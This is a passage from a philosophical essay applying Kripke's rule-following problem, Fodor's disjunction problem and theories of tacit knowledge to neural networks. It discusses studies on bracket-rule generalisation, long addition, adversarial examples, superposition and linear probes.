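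The researcher also has to discover the function one verdict at a time. Suppose again that mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible mushrooms. Ten probes were enough when she knew that the classifier checked for a list of required features. Without that knowledge, any division of the 1,024 mushrooms into two groups is possible, and there are 2^1,024 such divisions, a number with 309 digits. Each verdict on a new mushroom eliminates half of those that remain. After 1,000 verdicts, 24 mushrooms are still untested, and

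2^24 = 16,777,216

classifications fit everything she has seen. Half of these count any given untested mushroom as poisonous and half do not, so the verdicts alone give her no reason to expect either answer.

She could test the last 24, but nobody could test every photograph. She can instead test a random sample and accept a small risk of error. As with the 300 held-out photographs, if a proposed rule and the classifier agree on 300 random probes, she can say with 95% confidence that their rate of disagreement is below about 1%. More generally, after n probes without a disagreement, the limit is roughly 3/n.

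This limit holds only for the distribution she drew the probes from. Two rules that never disagree on one distribution may disagree constantly on another.

### Brackets that are equal or nested

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network on which most language models are based, to label strings of up to 40 round brackets True or False. Two rules fitted the training data equally well.

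Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. A string of length n satisfies the equal-count rule if

o(n) = c(n).

It satisfies the nested rule if, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

so that no bracket closes before one has opened. "(())" satisfies both rules, while "())(" satisfies only the first. In the training data, every string labelled True satisfied both rules and every string labelled False satisfied neither.

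The rules disagree on 16% of strings of length 20. Of the 1,048,576 possible strings, 184,756 have equal counts, and only 16,796 of these are nested, which leaves 167,960 on which the rules disagree. Someone drawing at random from the full set would soon find one of these, but no sample from the training distribution would include one, however large it was.

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers from one to three, along with the number of attention heads, the initial weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. Each network was trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each, and reached at least 99% accuracy on other strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that had equal counts but were not nested, so the equal-count rule gives True for all of them and the nested rule gives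 False.

One group of networks labelled all or nearly all the new strings True, and another labelled most of them False. A third group of 18 networks gave almost identical verdicts but fitted neither rule. They labelled a new string True if it began with an opening bracket and False if it began with a closing one.

Two short strings are enough to separate the three patterns. The string "())(" has equal counts, with two brackets of each kind, but it is not nested because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The string ")(" also has equal counts, but it breaks the nested rule at the first symbol.

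| Rule | "())(" | ")(" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal count | True | True |
| Nested | False | False |
| First symbol | True | False |

Li and colleagues conclude that a network tends either to follow a rule or not, with little in between, but their detailed counts are less clear-cut. Of the 270 networks, 66 labelled every new string True, 28 labelled at least 90% of them False, and 18 labelled strings by their first symbol. The other 158 did none of these, although some came close to labelling every string True. Only three networks followed the nested rule without exception.

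Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, sometimes changed a network's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. In Pettit's terms, the same examples exemplified different rules for two networks trained in almost the same way.

A researcher also could not have identified the rule by assuming that networks prefer the simpler one. Weight decay is supposed to discourage needless complexity, but it pushed networks with one or three layers towards the equal-count rule and networks with two layers towards the nesting rule. Li and colleagues infer that which rule is simpler depends on the network.

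### One rule or two

The 18 first-symbol networks cannot have used the first symbol alone on the training strings. Half of the strings labelled False began with an opening bracket, so that rule would have been right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks contain a circuit left over from early in training, which something else in the network overrides on familiar kinds of string but not on the new ones. As evidence, they point out that all 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which would tend to remove unused circuitry. Other one-layer networks seem to have used the first symbol for a while during training before they settled on equal count.

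On this account the networks have two rules, one for familiar strings and one for the rest. But a single rule also fits their verdicts:

True if the counts are equal and the string begins with an opening bracket, and False otherwise.

There are only three kinds of string to check. If the counts are unequal, the single rule gives False, which matches the training label. A nested string has equal counts and must begin with an opening bracket, so the rule gives True, which also matches. If the counts are equal but the string is not nested, the verdict depends only on the first symbol, as it did in the 18 networks.

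Plus and quus give different answers for some numbers, but the two descriptions of these networks give the same verdict on every string of the kinds Li and colleagues used, so no further string of those kinds could decide between them. Strings of odd length might provide some evidence, because the data contained none and such strings never have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. If a network labelled "(()" True, the single rule would be wrong. If it labelled the string False, someone who favoured two rules could say that the network treats odd strings as familiar.

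Whether the networks are wrong to label ")(" False depends on which concept they have. The label is a mistake if their concept is EQUAL COUNT and they apply it badly to unfamiliar strings, but it is correct if their concept covers only strings that have equal counts and begin with an opening bracket.

Kripke's finitude objection also returns for strings too long for the networks to take in. "Nested" and "nested, with at most 40 brackets" agree on every permitted input. To find out what a network would do with 50 brackets, somebody would first have to build a version with room for them, and its verdicts would depend partly on how they built it. A similar problem arises if we ask what the woman would say if she had a larger brain.

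### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also tried to predict how a network would treat the new strings from its activations on familiar ones alone. They examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much each position in a string draws on earlier positions. At the end of the string, where the network produces its verdict, some heads gave noticeably more weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, while others gave more weight to the remaining positions. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

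Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% labeled most of the new strings False. About a third of the networks that labeled most of the new strings False had no such head. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head or learned the nested rule.

The researchers compared this method with predictions from the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. When the combination of layers and weight decay had already appeared in other networks, predictions from these settings scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads themselves scored 0.85. When the combination was new, the settings scored 0.54, little better than guessing, and the heads scored 0.73.

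A head that finds badly placed brackets does not necessarily cause the network to label the string False. To test the heads' effect, the researchers forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that consistently picked out the badly placed brackets then labelled fewer of the new strings False, as expected. But most hierarchical heads picked out those brackets only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets. Networks with heads that behaved this way on the new strings labelled more of those strings False after the intervention, so these heads had apparently made the networks less likely to follow the nested rule.

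This result depends on how one classifies the heads. Li and colleagues identified the second type by its behaviour on familiar strings, but a quarter of those heads switched to picking out the badly placed brackets on new strings. Under that classification, which the researchers' predictions relied on, the intervention tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. The experiment therefore shows that a head associated with a rule need not help the network follow it, but not that the patterns used for prediction generally work against the rule.

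In a second experiment, on English grammar, Li and colleagues examined 79 networks that turned statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the verb of the main clause give the same, correct question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the two rules give different questions. Attention to the main verb in familiar sentences again helped to predict which rule a network would follow, but disrupting that attention made almost no difference to its behaviour, so Li and colleagues found no sign that the networks needed it to follow the rule.

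### Adding numbers longer than those in training

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They compare a model's training data to the woman's past sums, and argue that success on a finite set of further cases does not show that a model has acquired a general rule. The rule for addition stays the same as the numbers get longer, so a model that has learned it should be able to handle longer sums, perhaps with gradually more errors. If its accuracy suddenly collapses, they also infer that it learned only regularities confined to its training distribution.

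To test this, researchers trained several models on addition up to a certain number of digits and then gave them longer numbers to add. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
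| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The plus and quus problem does not predict whether a model will fail on longer numbers, although Barman and colleagues say it predicts the collapse. The woman in Kripke's example answers 125, just as an adder would. The sceptic's challenge applies to somebody who adds correctly whenever anyone tests her, so it would apply equally to a model that could add numbers of a thousand digits.

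The inference from collapse to a missing rule needs support other than Kripke's argument. People who know how to add often fail at long sums in their heads, so failure alone is weak evidence. The suddenness of the collapse is better evidence. If Lucie-7B were equally likely to make a mistake in any column, two more columns would hardly lower a score of 98.6%, so something evidently changes at the edge of the training range.

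The change may be in the model's ability to line up the digits. A model that has never seen a 31st digit has had no chance to learn where it belongs. The last row of the table supports this explanation. For that version of Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers marked which column each digit was in but gave no instructions for carrying, and the model could then add many of the longer numbers. This shows that help with columns can greatly extend the range of numbers a model can add. It does not show that the ordinary version had learned addition, because the researchers trained the two versions separately. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test a model's handling of long numerals as well as its ability to add, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

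For more detailed evidence, they gave larger models an explicit procedure for addition and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote down the correct steps for only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it filled the record of the answer with zeros. Its last recorded step would have given 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. It evidently did not get this answer from the steps it wrote down, though it may have used another sound method. These scores are weak evidence about current systems, because none of the models tested is among the strongest available now and Qwen3-32B had its separate reasoning mode switched off.

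Barman and colleagues also cite studies of model internals that found language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics and no general algorithm. If that is true of these models, it supports the paper's conclusion more directly than the collapse does.

But even a complete list of Lucie-7B's answers would leave open what its plus sign stands for. It could stand for addition, in which case the model gets most sums of 33-digit numbers wrong. It could also stand for a function that agrees with addition on nearly all shorter sums, in which case the model's answers to the longer ones are correct. Both interpretations fit every answer, and we can call the answers to the long sums wrong only if we have already decided that the sign stands for addition.

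## Which verdicts count as mistakes

If a model's verdicts are supposed to fix what its concepts refer to, we cannot first assume a referent and then count the verdicts that don't match it as mistakes. On the simplest theory of this kind, a concept refers to whatever the model applies it to, so no verdict, positive or negative, can be a mistake.

On this theory, when the mushroom classifier marks a deadly white mushroom "not poisonous", its concept excludes white mushrooms and the verdict is right. If the company retrains the classifier and it marks the same mushroom "poisonous", that verdict is also right, because the concept has changed with the output. The classifier's accuracy is 100% before and after retraining, so the company cannot say that retraining improved it. A defender of the theory therefore has to separate mistaken verdicts from correct ones without first saying what the concept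 refers to.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as a problem for causal theories of thought. On the crudest causal theory, a mental symbol refers to whatever causes it to occur. Horses cause people to think HORSE, so HORSE refers to horses. But a cow on a dark night may also cause someone to think HORSE. We would like to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse, but the theory implies that her concept refers to anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night, so she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a theorist can count any apparent error as correct by using "or" to add its cause to what the concept refers to.

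The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts thoughts with smoke. Smoke in a forest means fire only in the sense that there is no smoke there without fire, and this kind of meaning leaves no room for falsehood. Because thoughts can be false, a causal theory has to separate the causes that fix a symbol's reference from those that merely trigger it. According to the encyclopedia, no way of doing this has won general agreement.

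Landau and Keren apply the problem to the internal states of neural networks. An activation that occurs when a network processes pictures of dogs may also occur with a certain pattern of reflected light, or with a horse in poor lighting, and correlation alone cannot show which of these it represents. Finding similar patterns in several networks does not help either, because two networks can organise their inputs in the same way and that still would not settle what either represents.

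*Robustness without asymmetry* argues that the disjunction problem is a cluster of related problems, which need not have a single solution. Two of them matter for the mushroom classifier, and a theory could solve the first without solving the second. The first is to explain why a harmless lookalike marked "poisonous" might fall outside the classifier's concept. The second is to explain why the concept should be about mushrooms at all, rather than about the photographs through which mushrooms affect the network.

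### Verdicts under ideal conditions

One proposal is to count only the verdicts a thinker gives in good conditions. The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested something like this in 1977. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible season. Similarly, if someone calls a cow a horse on a dark night, that verdict does not help fix what HORSE refers to, because darkness is a bad condition for recognising animals. Chalmers and Jackson's demand for sufficient information and adequate reasoning is a more elaborate version of this idea.

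For an image classifier, the obvious good condition is a sharp, evenly lit photograph with nothing in the way. This would explain one apparent error: the classifier marked the harmless red mushroom "not poisonous" because the flash left glare on its cap, and in a better photograph it would have said "poisonous". But if the concept refers to toxic mushrooms, the better photograph would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. The classifier also marks the white mushroom "not poisonous" however good the photograph is. To count that verdict as a mistake, we would have to add a condition such as "with the results of a toxicity test", and we would have no reason to add it unless we already thought the concept referred to toxicity.

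For a language model, we might count only the answers it gives after reasoning at length. We can specify the length without mentioning the referent, but longer reasoning is not always better. In Barman and colleagues' experiment on addition, Qwen3-32B often reached the right sum after writing wrong steps, so a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. If we require the model to reason until it has considered everything relevant, we have to say what is relevant. For a mushroom, that depends on whether the concept is about toxicity or appearance.

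A third condition is agreement across paraphrases and repeated samples. If a model calls a described mushroom poisonous in 95 of 100 samples, we can treat the other five answers as slips. This test needs no assumption about the referent, but it removes only errors that vary between samples or paraphrases. Suppose toxicity is the right standard and the model gets a hard case right 40% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent samples will then be right only about 2% of the time, because the more common answer usually wins the majority. One model's boundary between yes and no hardly moved when Mayne and colleagues reworded their question about incomes, but a stable boundary can still be in the wrong place.

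Choosing the paraphrases also takes some knowledge of meaning. "Is this mushroom poisonous?" and "Would this mushroom make a person who ate it ill?" mean the same thing only if "poisonous" refers to toxicity. A researcher who requires the model to answer both the same way has already ruled out the possibility that the model's word refers to red-capped mushrooms.

Fodor raised two further objections. Suppose that in good light only horses make a person think HORSE. Her concept might still refer only to well-lit horses, since the light also helps to cause the thought. And even if the concept refers to horses when the light is good, we would still need a reason why it doesn't refer to both horses and cows after dark.

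### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution drops the idea of good conditions and looks at how the causes of a symbol depend on one another. A cow on a dark night causes the thought HORSE only because horses do, and the cow resembles one. If horses stopped causing the thought, so would cows. But a person who learned to recognise cows in the dark would go on thinking HORSE when she saw a horse. In general, a symbol "X" refers to Xs if:

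1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. where anything else, Y, causes "X"s, that link depends on the link from Xs to "X"s, and not the other way round;
3. the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would break the others at once.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but their saliva did not refer to food. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that Fodor explained how the theory solves the disjunction problem differently in 1987 and 1990, and that both accounts differ from the usual summary.)

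If every toxic mushroom turned brown overnight, toxic mushrooms would no longer cause the mushroom classifier to output "poisonous", but red, warty caps still would. If we altered the network so that red, warty caps had no effect, the toxic mushrooms that now cause the output would stop causing it too. The link from toxicity to the output therefore depends on the link from the cap's appearance to the output, and not the reverse. By Fodor's test, the concept refers to red, warty mushrooms.

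By the same reasoning, the test favours a pattern of pixels over any kind of mushroom. If a fault in the camera turned reds into greens, red caps would stop causing the output, but the old pattern of pixels would still cause it. Fodor discussed this difficulty for people, whose thoughts about dogs depend on patterns of light on the retina. The difficulty gets worse when many different patterns can cause the same thought, because breaking the link from any one of them leaves the others in place. No link is then basic, and the theory gives the symbol no meaning.

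The third condition excludes dependences in the classifier's history, so it rules out the reply that red caps came to cause the output only because annotators had labelled toxic mushrooms "poisonous". Theories that appeal to training can use that dependence, but it is not a fact about the verdicts the finished network gives.

Two other standard objections apply to networks. The first is that an electrode in the brain could trigger a symbol regardless of what dogs or horses can do, which breaks the second condition. Researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks when they write new values into the activations. The second objection concerns things that a thinker cannot tell apart. People once could not distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, and called both "jade". If jadeite stopped causing the thought JADE, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa, so neither link is basic. Two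 species of mushroom that look identical in every photograph would be related to the classifier's output in the same way.

Critics also ask why the dependence should hold, that is, why a lookalike should cause the output only because toxic mushrooms do. The natural explanation, that the thinker mistakes the lookalike for a toxic mushroom, already uses the idea of a thought about toxic mushrooms, which the theory was supposed to explain.

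The theory looks more promising for a language model. Suppose a model calls a mushroom poisonous when a description mentions a red, warty cap, but stops doing so when told that the species is harmless. Suppose it also calls brown mushrooms poisonous when told that they damage the liver. Its response to red caps then seems to depend on its response to toxicity, and a researcher could test for that dependence with counterfactual probes. But the probes would show only how the model's verdicts respond to words such as "liver", and the reference of those words also needs fixing.

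### How a small change flips a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a different answer. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, it labelled the picture "gibbon". The case is useful for testing theories of error because the network's answer looks absurd even though the photograph is clear.

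A simple classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each number x_i in a photograph by a weight w_i, adds up the results, and answers "gibbon" if the total is high enough. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε should raise the ones with positive weights and lower the ones with negative weights. The total then rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The attack works because it changes them all in ways that push the total in the same direction. If each change adds 0.0001 to the total, together they add about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.04.

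An attacker with access to a deep network's parameters can calculate which small change to each pixel would most raise the score she wants. She makes these changes, then recalculates because the network has no fixed weight for each pixel. She repeats this while keeping the picture within a set distance of the original. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, define an adversarial example formally as an input x′ for which

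‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where x is the original, f is the classifier and ε is the permitted distance. But two photographs on either side of a real boundary would also satisfy this, so Stevinson and colleagues add that the true class must stay the same. In an artificial task they calculate the true class from a known rule, and for photographs they keep the label that people gave the original. The usual definition of an adversarial example thus takes for granted what the label is supposed to refer to.

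Browne and Swift (2020) observe in *Semantics and Explanation* that, without that addition, adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations. Giving the white mushroom a red cap and adding invisible noise to its photograph are both small edits that reverse a verdict. People find the first informative and the second bizarre because they can say what changed only in the first.

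### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Researchers had at first tended to treat these examples as malfunctions. In the paper, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, where the correct label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if that average falls below zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

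Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features carry real information using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a picture of, say, a dog, chose another category, such as "cat", and altered the picture slightly until a trained network labelled it "cat". They then stored it with that label, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network from scratch only on pictures altered this way, then tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

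In one version, they chose the new category at random, so what a person could see in a picture gave almost no information about its label. In the other, they gave every picture in a given category the same new label. A network that learned from the visible shapes in those pictures would systematically mislabel ordinary photographs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They also made altered pictures that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different initial weights. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

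| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, same new label for a whole category | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool one network only, random label | not tested | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool one network only, same label for a category | not tested | 7.8% |

The original result has held up, though Crawford and colleagues' figure for the harder version is ten points lower. In the first two kinds of altered picture, the invisible changes evidently contained something that helps to identify real cats. The last two rows show that a network can also go wrong without any such pattern, and Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs. When they allowed changes of up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinarily trained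 network had little effect on the other networks. At 8 levels, almost none were like this. They think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial examples might not come from non-robust features.

The commentator Eric Wallace questioned this interpretation of the main result, arguing that the new network was simply learning from the old one, which had chosen the alterations and had itself learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the pictures could pass on information only through non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. They describe the features as shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

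More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store information. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature slightly activates the others it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that an attacker combines many of these small activations to activate a chosen feature. They suggest that training on mislabelled pictures works because the alterations contain combinations of useful features. In small artificial networks, they showed that increasing superposition made attacks more effective, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect and had to measure superposition indirectly.

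Stevinson and colleagues predicted the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between features. The attacks they found by searching pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and found that networks trained against attacks dropped exactly the weak ones. But he had defined the weak features as the non-robust ones, and the networks only reconstructed their inputs, so the result is little evidence of how an image classifier treats pandas.

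### Misapplying our concept, or applying another

On one interpretation of the panda example, the network's concept GIBBON refers to gibbons, and the network has misapplied it to the altered picture. On another, the concept refers to pictures with a certain pattern, most of which show gibbons. The altered picture has that pattern, so the label is correct and the engineers have misunderstood it.

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is compatible with both readings. It shows that the pattern the network responds to is real and not just noise, which may seem to favour the second reading. But the pattern is useful for identifying the animals that people call cats or gibbons, so the network might use it as a sign of gibbons, as a doctor uses a rash to recognise measles, and go wrong when an attacker forges it.

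People's inability to see a pattern does not settle whether a verdict based on it is a mistake. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, points out that many animals have a fourth kind of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. Networks may likewise detect real patterns that people miss, for instance in how proteins fold.

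Buckner places artefacts between real patterns and random noise. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, like lens flare in a photograph or the apparent drop in pitch as a train's horn passes. Artefacts can be informative. When a computer approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. Someone timing heartbeats can use the overshoot to find the jump, but someone who used it to measure the heart's voltage and set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. Whether such a pattern counts as an error may therefore depend on what people use it for.

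If Buckner is right, the network's label might be a mistake when a zoo uses it to count gibbons and correct when an engineer uses it to detect a pattern of pixels. Whether a verdict is a mistake would then depend partly on who is using it. Buckner also suggests looking for features that different machine-learning methods find independently, since these are less likely to be artefacts of one method. But several methods could all find a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons, and their agreement would not make the concept refer to that pattern.

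The network may also be doing a slightly different task from the one people have in mind. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw adversarial images and guessed, better than chance, which labels a machine would give them. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and nobody had trained the networks to tell the difference. For some of these images, the label might be correct as a description of what the image resembles.

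Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs, altered pictures that fool only one network, are the best candidates for mistakes that we can identify from verdicts alone. The researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the bugs and ordinary adversarial pictures, as they had done with the network's training pictures. The bugs went back to their original label about 86% of the time, while the ordinary adversarial pictures kept their new label about 95% of the time. If we count only verdicts that survive such changes, most of the bugs are errors and most of the ordinary adversarial pictures are not.

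This condition can be stated without referring to cats or gibbons, but engineers chose those changes because a cat is still a cat when its picture is flipped. For a network that reads road signs, flipping a left-turn arrow would change the correct answer. The choice of changes therefore depends on what the engineers want the labels to mean. Most adversarial examples also pass the test, including those that look most like mistakes to us.

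### When a language model changes its answer

A language model may change its verdict when asked to reconsider. The common ink cap is an edible mushroom that makes people ill if they drink alcohol with it. Suppose a model first classifies the mushroom as not poisonous and then as poisonous. The first verdict may have left out the effect of alcohol, in which case the model has corrected an error by a standard it already had. Or the first verdict may have taken alcohol into account, and the model has changed whether this kind of illness counts, in which case it may now be using "poisonous" for a different concept.

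The model gives the same two verdicts in both cases, but further questions could help to distinguish the cases. A researcher could mention the alcohol from the start and see whether the first answer changes. She could also ask about other foods that are harmful only in combination. If the model already calls those poisonous, its first answer about the ink cap was out of line with its other verdicts. If it calls none of them poisonous until it reconsiders the ink cap, and all of them poisonous afterwards, a change of concept is more plausible. This comparison works only if most of the other verdicts are correct, since otherwise the exception could be the correct one.

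A new answer may also reflect only what is in the conversation, as Llama 3.3 70B's answers to its own revised problems often did in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' 2025 experiment. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be responding to the question rather than to anything about the mushroom. GPT-4o's recognition that its own words did not rhyme is better evidence of correction, because that judgment agreed with the definition GPT-4o had already given.

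A researcher could reduce the influence of the conversation by starting 100 conversations with the answer "poisonous" and another 100 with "not poisonous", then asking the model to reconsider. If about 90 in each group ended with "poisonous", reflection would be leading to the same answer regardless of the starting one. If most conversations in each group switched answers, the request to reconsider would be making the model reverse whichever answer it started with. The first result would give some reason to prefer the verdict reached on reflection, although models can also converge on a mistake.

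Saying that a model changed its concept during a conversation can also mislead. A deployed model's parameters normally stay the same while it talks, and it may give its first answer again in a new conversation. It was disposed all along to say "not poisonous" when asked quickly and "poisonous" after reflection. The researcher has to decide which of these dispositions bears on what the concept refers to, and she can't decide this from the order in which they appear.

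If the company retrains the classifier with added photographs of deadly white mushrooms labelled "poisonous", it may learn to mark them correctly by the field guide's standard. The engineers will say they have fixed a mistake, but the classifier's verdicts would have changed in the same way if they had instead replaced a concept of red, warty mushrooms with a concept of mushrooms that are either red and warty or white.

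## Whether internal structure can settle what verdicts leave open

Retraining the mushroom classifier changes its parameters as well as its verdicts. If a researcher can't tell from the verdicts which concept the classifier has, she can examine its parameters and activations. What she should look for depends on what it takes to follow a rule without being able to state it. Philosophers of language were debating this question decades before anyone could inspect a trained network.

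### Fitting a rule and following it

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but a rule guides a person's behaviour only if she knows the rule and can state it. Two grammars may allow the same English sentences, so that everything a speaker says fits both. Quine doubted that it made sense to say she was unconsciously following one grammar rather than the other.

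In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans proposed an account of what it means to know a theory tacitly. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence joins one name to one predicate. One theory of this language could list the meanings of all 100 sentences. A compositional theory would have 21 clauses, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits both. Evans held that she tacitly knows the compositional theory if a single state in her explains her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. An injury that destroyed this state would make her lose her understanding of all ten together, whereas someone who had learned the sentences separately could lose one and keep the other nine.

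Martin Davies developed this into a general requirement that wherever a theory derives several results from one clause, one state in the speaker must be a common cause of the corresponding judgments. The mushroom classifier could meet it without being able to state any rule. If one group of units responds to red caps, and disabling it changes the verdicts on red-capped mushrooms generally, the classifier has tacit knowledge of a rule about caps.

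Evans did not count such a state as a belief. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as keeping the substance away from her children or giving it to an enemy, whereas the classifier's state only produces labels.

Christopher Peacocke applied a similar idea to individual concepts. In *Implicit Conceptions, Understanding and Rationality* (1998), he argued that a state with a definite content can explain how someone applies a concept, even if she cannot state that content or states it wrongly. Newton and Leibniz worked successfully with limits long before mathematicians defined them satisfactorily. On Peacocke's view, they had an implicit conception of a limit, which the later definition made explicit.

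If an implicit conception fixes what a concept refers to, a thinker can make mistakes by her own standard. Suppose the classifier's units for caps and warts normally produce the label "poisonous", but glare from a flash stops them from responding to a red, warty cap. We could call the resulting label, "not poisonous", an error without assuming that the concept refers to toxic mushrooms, though we would still have to decide that the glare was interference and not part of the rule. The label on the deadly white mushroom would not be an error by this standard, because the units for caps and warts were working normally when they didn't respond to it.

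### Two machines with the same verdicts

Suppose again that mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features. A lookup machine stores a verdict for each of the 1,024 possible mushrooms, and a colour machine checks whether the cap is red. If the stored verdicts match the colour rule, nobody can tell the machines apart by asking for verdicts. Damaging them would reveal the difference, because erasing an entry in the lookup machine affects one mushroom, while disabling the colour machine's detector could affect all 512 with red caps.

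Ned Block imagined a lookup machine, a computer whose programmers had stored sensible replies to everything a person might say at every stage of a conversation. It could talk as well as a person, but Block denied that it was intelligent. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, uses the example to criticise Microsoft researchers who had judged GPT-4's intelligence from its outputs. He points out that when a child passes a psychological test, we already know that her brain works much as an adult's does, whereas we have no comparable knowledge of a language model.

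Block's example is about intelligence, and a lookup table might still refer to the same things as a rule that gives the same verdicts. Grzankowski's example bears more directly on reference. Two mortgage models have never approved a Hispanic American applicant. One is sensitive to a financially irrelevant property that happens to belong to exactly those applicants. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it to make decisions. The models agree about everyone who has applied, yet only one has an internal state that refers to an ethnic group. A counterfactual probe could tell the models apart, but only if somebody thought of the irrelevant property, and looking inside the model is one way to discover it.

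In 2022 Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary". They traced this ability to three main groups of attention heads. One group detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and the third copies the remaining name. Grzankowski doubts that this amounts to linguistic competence, because nothing in the procedure represents who is giving something to whom. The procedure picks out the name that occurs once, though someone who saw only the answers might say that the model had identified the recipient. A sentence that named both people twice would distinguish these two candidate referents, because it would still have a recipient but no name that occurs only once.

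### Reading a concept off the activations

The simplest tool for finding such a procedure is a linear probe. A researcher collects the activations h from one layer, notes which photographs show a red cap, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

w·h + b > 0

when the cap is red. If the formula also works on new photographs, the layer carries information about red caps in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

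However, the network may not use this information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Baker and colleagues therefore treat linear decoding as evidence only that a system could use the information, not that it does.

Concept activation vectors go a little further. The researcher supplies pictures that show a feature, such as warts, and random pictures for comparison. She finds the flat boundary that best separates the network's activations for the two sets. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. She then checks how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "poisonous". If it usually does, the network's output is sensitive to whatever the direction stands for, which may not be warts.

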